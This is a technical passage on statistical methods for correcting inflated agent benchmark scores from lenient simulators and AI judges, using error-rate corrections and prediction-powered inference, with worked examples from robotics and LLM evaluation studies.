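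Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval for the gap between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points. The estimate was no longer wrong with high confidence, but the interval was too wide to show which model was better.

Before sharing a calibration set between two models, Fiedler recommends estimating 1 − f − m separately for each and reporting the difference with its uncertainty. Sharing isn't justified if the interval for that difference excludes zero, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, one judge passed this check, and the two models' real success rates differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The raw gap was 4.6 points, so the correction made the estimate less accurate.

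The effect of a wrong error rate depends on the agent. If the assumed f is slightly too low, the corrected rate is too high by about (1 − θ)/(1 − f − m) times the error. For the invented 10% agent, each point of error in f moves the result by 1.5 points, while each point of error in m moves it by less than 0.2. For a weak agent, most of the calibration effort should therefore go into estimating f.

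### Putting bounds on the error rates

The ordinary correction estimates f and m first and then treats them as fixed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates θ, f and m together by constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed results most likely while keeping f and m within set bounds.

They designed it for estimating how often a language model's answers fail, with an AI judge. Written for benchmark successes, the quantity to maximise is:

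a log[(1 − m)θ] + b log[mθ] + c log[f(1 − θ)] + d log[(1 − f)(1 − θ)] + S log p + F log(1 − p)

The calibration set supplies the first four counts: correct successes (a), misses (b), false positives (c) and correct failures (d). S and F are the successes and failures among the remaining benchmark runs, whose true outcomes are unknown. As before, p is f + (1 − f − m)θ.

Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the calibration counts. They use the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. For Qwen3-1.7B in TextWorld, one miss in seven successes would put m between about 8% and 38%, while 69 false positives in 193 failures would put f between about 32% and 40%. The ranges narrow as the calibration set grows.

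In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods that don't divide the data into groups. This gain is modest, since it makes typical errors only about 5% smaller. It was largest when there were few human labels.

The method doesn't solve the problem of applying one agent's error rates to another, because Shen and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same language model. They also prove that fixing an error rate at a wrong value causes a bias that more data won't remove. Bounds from Qwen3-1.7B would cause the same kind of bias for Qwen3-8B, because they would exclude its f of 100%.

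### A check that never fires

No choice of error rates can correct the score from a check that gives every run the same result. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe such a check in *Catching One in Five*. The automatic quality gate for a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore flagged none of 100 test conversations. Human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, including problems with carts and order confirmation.

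In this case a positive result is a defect, and the measured rate p is zero. The numerator of the correction is then −f, so the estimated defect rate can't be above zero if the denominator is positive. If the gate never flags anything, f is 0% and m is 100%, so the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. A benchmark has the same problem when its success check passes every run, as the TextWorld simulator did with Qwen3-8B.

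The gate reported no failures because of how the developers had connected it. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the notes written by a separate AI judge. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. A developer in this position could calibrate the judge's notes against human reviews, because the notes, unlike the gate's results, vary from one conversation to the next.

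### When separate rates help

Separate error rates for easy and hard tasks help when the simulator's error rates differ between the two and the agents fail different mixes of them. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, there are no misses, and f is 20% on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. The developer calibrates with a weak agent that really fails 40 easy and 50 hard tasks. The simulator counts 8 of the easy failures and 30 of the hard ones as successes, so the agent's overall f is 38/90, or 42%.

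A stronger agent succeeds on 45 easy and 15 hard tasks, so its real success rate is 60%. The simulator adds 1 false positive on the easy tasks and 21 on the hard ones, for a score of 82%. Correcting with the overall f gives 69%, which is too high because the stronger agent's failures are mostly on hard tasks, where the simulator counts a larger share of failures as successes. Correcting each group separately gives 90% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, which average to the real rate of 60%.

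Shen and colleagues grouped answers by how confident the AI judge was and estimated separate error rates for each group. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce.

Each group needs enough calibration cases of its own, though, and grouping by difficulty works only if agents have similar error rates within each group. In TextWorld, the simulator may be more likely to pass a strong agent's failures because the agent gets further into the task. Grouping tasks by difficulty wouldn't remove that difference in error rates between agents.

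*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a conveniently chosen calibration set can be wrong for the full data if some items are harder to label than others. Simulator developers may be similarly tempted to repeat only the tasks that are quick, safe and easy to reset. If the simulator handles those tasks unusually well, the estimated f will be too low and the corrected scores too high. Choosing the calibration tasks at random from the benchmark avoids this bias.

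Separate error rates for each agent are safer when the agents differ in ability or design, but measuring them uses up most of the saving in real trials. Suppose a developer measured an f of 30% on an old version of an agent, and f is 45% for the new one. If the new version's real success rate is 10%, correcting its score with the old error rates would give 32.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise in f, the developer would need about 160 real failures from each version. Collecting them from the new version would take nearly 180 real trials, and those trials alone would measure its success rate to within about 4 percentage points.

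## Correcting a score with paired real trials

A developer who can run an agent in the real environment a few dozen times can measure the inflation directly with paired trials, without knowing the error rates. The agent attempts many tasks in simulation and a random few of them in the real environment as well. The developer calculates the real result minus the simulated result for each of those few tasks, then adds the average difference to the simulated score.

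Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine-learning predictions. In a benchmark, the simulated results take the place of the predictions. For a simple average, the method is the same as an older one from survey statistics.

### The estimate and its weight

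Let n be the number of paired tasks, and N the number of further tasks that the agent attempts only in simulation. On the paired tasks, the real success rate is θ_n and the simulated one is p_n. On the further tasks, the simulated success rate is p_N. The corrected score is:

estimate = p_N + (θ_n − p_n)

If the simulator adds 26 points on average, p_N and p_n are both about 26 points too high, and the excess cancels. The developer doesn't need to know where the 26 points come from. A worse simulator makes the estimate noisier but doesn't push it up or down on average.

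The cancellation works only if the paired tasks and the further tasks are random samples of the tasks of interest. The stronger agent from the previous section succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones in reality, but scores 92% and 72% in simulation. Overall, its real success rate is 60% and its simulated score is 82%. If the developer pairs only easy tasks, the average difference is −2 points and the corrected score is 80%.

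Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ that controls how much the simulation counts:

estimate = θ_n + λ(p_N − p_n)

With λ = 0, the estimate is the result of the real trials alone. With λ = 1, it is the first formula again. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because p_N and p_n have the same expected value. The weight does change the variance. If Y is the real result of a task and S the simulated one, each 1 or 0, then:

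variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, S) + λ² Var(S)] / n + λ² Var(S) / N

The variance is smallest when:

λ = Cov(Y, S) / [(1 + n/N) Var(S)]

### Fifty real trials and a lenient simulator

Suppose an agent scores 36% on 1,000 simulated tasks, and the developer runs 50 other tasks in both places:

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| **Simulated failure** | 1 | 30 | 31 |
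| **Total** | 6 | 44 | 50 |

On the pairs, the real success rate is 12% and the simulated success rate is 38%. Var(Y) is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106, and Var(S) is 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.236. The covariance is the share of tasks that succeed both in simulation and in the real trial, minus the product of the two success rates. That is 0.10 − 0.12 × 0.38, or 0.054. The best weight is therefore 0.054/(1.05 × 0.236), or about 0.22.

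| Weight λ | Estimate | Variance compared with real trials alone | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real trials alone) | 12% | 1 | ±9.0 |
| 0.22 (best weight) | 11.6% | 0.89 | ±8.5 |
| 1 (full weight) | 10% | 2.3 | ±13.7 |

Giving the simulated results full weight removes the inflation but more than doubles the variance, because the simulator's 14 false positives add noise to the difference. The best weight cuts the variance by about 11%, so a thousand simulated runs helped about as much as six extra real trials would have. The correction does replace the inflated 36%, but nearly all of the corrected score's precision comes from the 50 real trials.

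### When simulation saves real trials

With the best weight, the simulation removes this share of the variance:

share removed = ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between one agent's real and simulated results on the same tasks, which is 0.35 in the example. If simulated runs are plentiful, ρ² is also the share of real trials the developer can save without losing precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of them, and a correlation of about 0.7 saves half. Many robotics papers report correlations near 1, but these are calculated across the scores of different agents, so they don't predict this saving.

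Giving the simulator full weight (λ = 1) produces a lower variance than ignoring it (λ = 0) only if the best weight is above one half, because the variance is a parabola in λ that has the same value at zero and at twice the best weight. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent condition in terms of the covariance.

The saving depends on the agent as well as the simulator. A lenient simulator saves the least real testing for agents with low real success rates, and it also inflates their scores the most. With an f of 30% and an m of 10%, the saving can't exceed 14% for an agent that really succeeds on 10% of tasks, 38% for one that succeeds on 50%, or 34% for one that succeeds on 80%.

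The TextWorld counts from Huang and colleagues are an extreme case, in which the method saves few or no real trials. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 3.5% of tasks in reality but scored 37.5% in the simulator, and the correlation implies a saving of at most 4%. Their retrained simulator halved this agent's false positives, but the saving would still be only about 6%. For Qwen3-8B, the simulator passed every run, so p_N and p_n are both 100% and the estimate equals the real success rate on the paired tasks. This saves no real trials, but it does give a usable estimate, which the Rogan–Gladen formula cannot do in this case.

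Even a perfect simulator can save only a limited share of real trials if the agent's results are partly random. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, and the simulator reproduces those chances exactly. One simulated run per task has a correlation of only 0.375 with one real run, which saves 14% of the real trials. Averaging many simulated runs of each task raises the saving to 37.5%. The formulas allow averaging because S can be any number, not just 0 or 1.

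### Compared with correcting by error rates

The same 50 pairs could supply error rates for the Rogan–Gladen correction. They give an f of 32% and an m of 17%. The corrected score is then 8%, with a margin of about 26 points, nearly three times the margin of the real trials alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two corrections for 0/1 results when the calibration cases are a random sample. They prove that in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen correction has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference at full weight, unless the judge is perfect. Prediction-powered inference at the best weight does at least as well as either, and matches maximum likelihood, the approach to which Shen and colleagues added bounds. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it uses only f and m from the calibration set, not how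 often the agent really succeeded there.

They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with two AI judges predicting the votes. Each comparison used 41 to 49 of the votes, about 10%, for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction, 35 to 44 at full weight and 27 to 30 with the best weight.

A method that beats the Rogan–Gladen correction may still be little better than using the human votes alone. The judges' 1 − f − m ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, which implies that using them would save between about 2% and 22% of the votes. A developer could have ignored the worst judges and lost almost nothing.

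The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the calibration set is not a random sample of the agent's own runs, for example when the only real trials come from an older agent. But it requires f and m to be the same for both agents, and they often aren't.

### SureSim: 60 real objects and up to 2,100 simulated ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. Its method, SureSim, always uses full weight.

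One experiment tested whether an agent that had learned to put a tomato on a plate could do the same with other objects. It used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and a 3D model of each made from a single photograph. The agent attempted each object from five starting positions, both on a real robot arm and in a physics engine. The score for real trials gave partial credit, such as 0.75 for a successful grasp followed by a failed placement. Hundreds of further objects, from an existing library of 3D models, appeared only in simulation.

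To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, they also gave the agent the same random seed in both. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions.

With 60 paired objects and 700 others, the 90% interval for the agent's average score was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 points using the real trials alone. The second agent, π0, put objects in a box.

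| Agent and starting positions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato agent, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last row, π0 averaged 98% in real trials. Its few failures were unrelated to the simulated ones, so subtracting the simulated results only added noise, even though the simulator's average was only 5 points too low.

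Based on the variances, the saving for the tomato agent should be over 40%, well above what the team found. The likely reason is that SureSim's intervals are guaranteed to hold for any number of trials, which makes them wider than the usual 95% margins, which are approximations for large samples. With 60 trials, the guarantee seems worth the extra width. In a test that treated one version of the physics engine as the real environment, a related method that estimates its weighting from the paired data became less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew.

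The guarantee, however, assumes that the paired and simulation-only objects come from the same population, and the simulation-only objects came from a separate library. For π0 with four positions, the average simulated score was 82.0 on the paired objects and 77.2 on the others. At full weight, this difference moves the estimate from 82.5, the average of the real trials, to about 78. If the library's objects were harder, that shift of about 5 points is an error that the interval doesn't cover. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists, and treat their 120 objects as an approximation.

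### MetaFine: three sets of 20 trials

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar protocol into MetaFine, a benchmark for precise robot tasks. (A different team developed CureWM.) MetaFine draws task configurations at random and assigns each laboratory the ones it must run on a real robot, so a laboratory can't choose the easy ones. The laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, and MetaFine turns the scan into a simulated copy.

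The team tested the protocol on one task, grasping an object shaped like the letter E. Each agent had 1,000 simulated runs and three separate sets of 20 paired trials. Another 300 real trials served as a reference.

| Agent | Reference (300 real trials) | 20 real trials alone | Corrected with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π0 | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

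The corrected figures are closer together and, on average, closer to the reference. For π0.5, their standard deviation is 2.6 points instead of 11.5. The team concludes that the correction makes small real-world tests much more stable.

The paired results don't support that conclusion. In π0.5's 60 pairs, the real and simulated results agreed only 41 times, and their correlation was 0.32. The difference between them had a variance of 0.310, compared with 0.216 for the real results alone. At full weight, which the protocol uses, a corrected score from 20 pairs should therefore have a standard error of 12.5 points, compared with 10.4 for the real trials alone. For π0, whose results agreed in 45 of 60 pairs, the standard errors are 11.3 and 10.9. The corrected scores probably agreed closely by chance, as three sets are too few to measure spread reliably.

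The best weights, about 0.30 for π0.5 and 0.46 for π0, would have cut the variance by about 10% and 22%, respectively. Those reductions are worthwhile, but an estimate from 20 real trials would still be imprecise.

### Choosing the number of real trials

With plentiful simulated runs and the best weight, a 95% margin of d requires about this many paired trials:

n = (1.96/d)² × θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²)

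The table uses a margin of 5 points and the simulator with an f of 30% and an m of 10%:

| Real success rate | Real trials without simulation | Paired trials with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 119 |
| 50% | 384 | 240 |
| 80% | 246 | 163 |

The developer doesn't know θ or ρ beforehand and has to estimate them roughly from a small pilot of paired trials. If the pilot tasks are a random sample, their trials can count towards the final total. The correlation estimated from a pilot is very uncertain, though. With 50 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.35 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.57, so simulation could reduce the number of real trials needed by anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. It is safer to plan for the number of real trials needed without simulation.

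Adding more simulated runs soon stops helping much. With ten times as many simulated tasks as paired ones, the factor 1 + n/N is 1.1, which already gives 91% of the possible saving. In SureSim's experiment with π0, which used 60 pairs, the interval stopped narrowing noticeably after about 500 simulated runs.

The simple margins are unreliable when the agent rarely succeeds. If it fails all 50 real trials, the estimated variance of Y and the best weight are both zero, so the formula gives 0% with no margin of error. But 50 failures in 50 trials are consistent with a real success rate of up to about 7%. Intervals designed for small samples, like SureSim's, avoid this false certainty.

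### New agents and comparisons

Each new agent needs its own paired trials, because inflation depends on the agent. In the same invented simulator, the agent with a real success rate of 10% has a difference of −26 points. Adding that difference to the 78% score of the agent whose real rate is 80% would give 52%. A new version of an old agent also needs its own trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a similar warning about new families of robot agents.

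To compare agents A and B, the developer runs both on the same paired tasks and replaces each result with a difference, A's result minus B's. The formulas stay the same:

estimated gap = real gap on the paired tasks + λ(simulated gap on the further tasks − simulated gap on the paired tasks)

The relevant correlation is now between the real and simulated differences. It may be lower than the correlation for either agent, so the developer has to estimate it separately. Suppose the agents' real success rates differ by 10 points and the agents get different results on 30% of tasks. Both agents would need to attempt about 228 real tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With a correlation of 0.5 between the differences, about 171 would be enough.

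Fiedler simulated comparisons between two language models with a true gap of 5 points, with an AI judge marking the answers. Prediction-powered inference with separate calibration data for each model stayed accurate even when the judge was much better at marking one model's answers, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 95% of the time. Fiedler recommends estimating the uncertainty of a comparison by resampling whole tasks and keeping both models' results together, since a hard task tends to lower both scores.

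### When the tasks, simulator or real environment change

If the mix of tasks changes, the old average difference may no longer apply. A developer who knows the new mix can sometimes correct for this. In the example of easy and hard tasks, separate paired trials for each group would give the right rates, 90% and 30%, and the developer could weight them by the new mix. This doesn't work for kinds of tasks that have no paired trials.

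Missing real results are harder to correct. Suppose a team stops a robot trial whenever a collision looks likely and leaves those trials out of the results. The remaining trials overstate the real success rate, even before the team adds simulated results. Song and colleagues find the same problem in data on house prices. When the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself, every method they tested gave biased results, including the one that used only the observed prices. The team should count stopped trials as failures, or at least report how many there were.

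A change to the simulator is easier to deal with, provided the agent and the real environment stay the same. The developer can keep the real results and rerun only the simulated half of each pair and the further simulated tasks. Mixing results from the old and new simulators would stop p_N and p_n from cancelling.

However, the developer can't reuse real trials that the new simulator was trained on. A video model trained on an agent's recorded failures may reproduce those failures accurately and still turn new ones into successes. The average difference on the old pairs would then be too small, and much of the inflation would remain. In the house-price data, reusing the training cases this way made the intervals too narrow. The developer should set some real trials aside before training.

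This correction requires real trials. If there are none, a second, more detailed simulator can stand in for the real environment, as in some of SureSim's tests, but the corrected score then estimates the agent's success rate in that simulator. The other option is to use error rates from another agent, which carries the risks described in the previous section.

### Software and web agents

No published study appears to have used prediction-powered inference to correct the simulated scores of software or web agents, or scores from simulated users. Research on making tests of these agents cheaper has used other methods. *PACE* (2026) predicts an agent's benchmark score from cheaper tests that don't involve acting as an agent. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of a run whether it will succeed, so the tester can stop it early. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*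 (2026) examines when part of a benchmark is enough to choose between two agents.

These predictions could replace the simulated results. A tester could stop most runs early, let a random few finish, and use the finished runs to correct the predicted success rate.

One likely reason for the lack of studies is that real runs are often cheap. *PACE* estimates that a task in SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, costs about $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so all 500 tasks cost about $600. Saving 20% of that would hardly justify building a simulator.

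Customer service is a better candidate for this correction, because human participants cost far more than simulated ones. The study with 451 people already has results from both human and simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. But people playing the same customer can behave very differently, which limits how well any simulated customer can predict the result of a single conversation.
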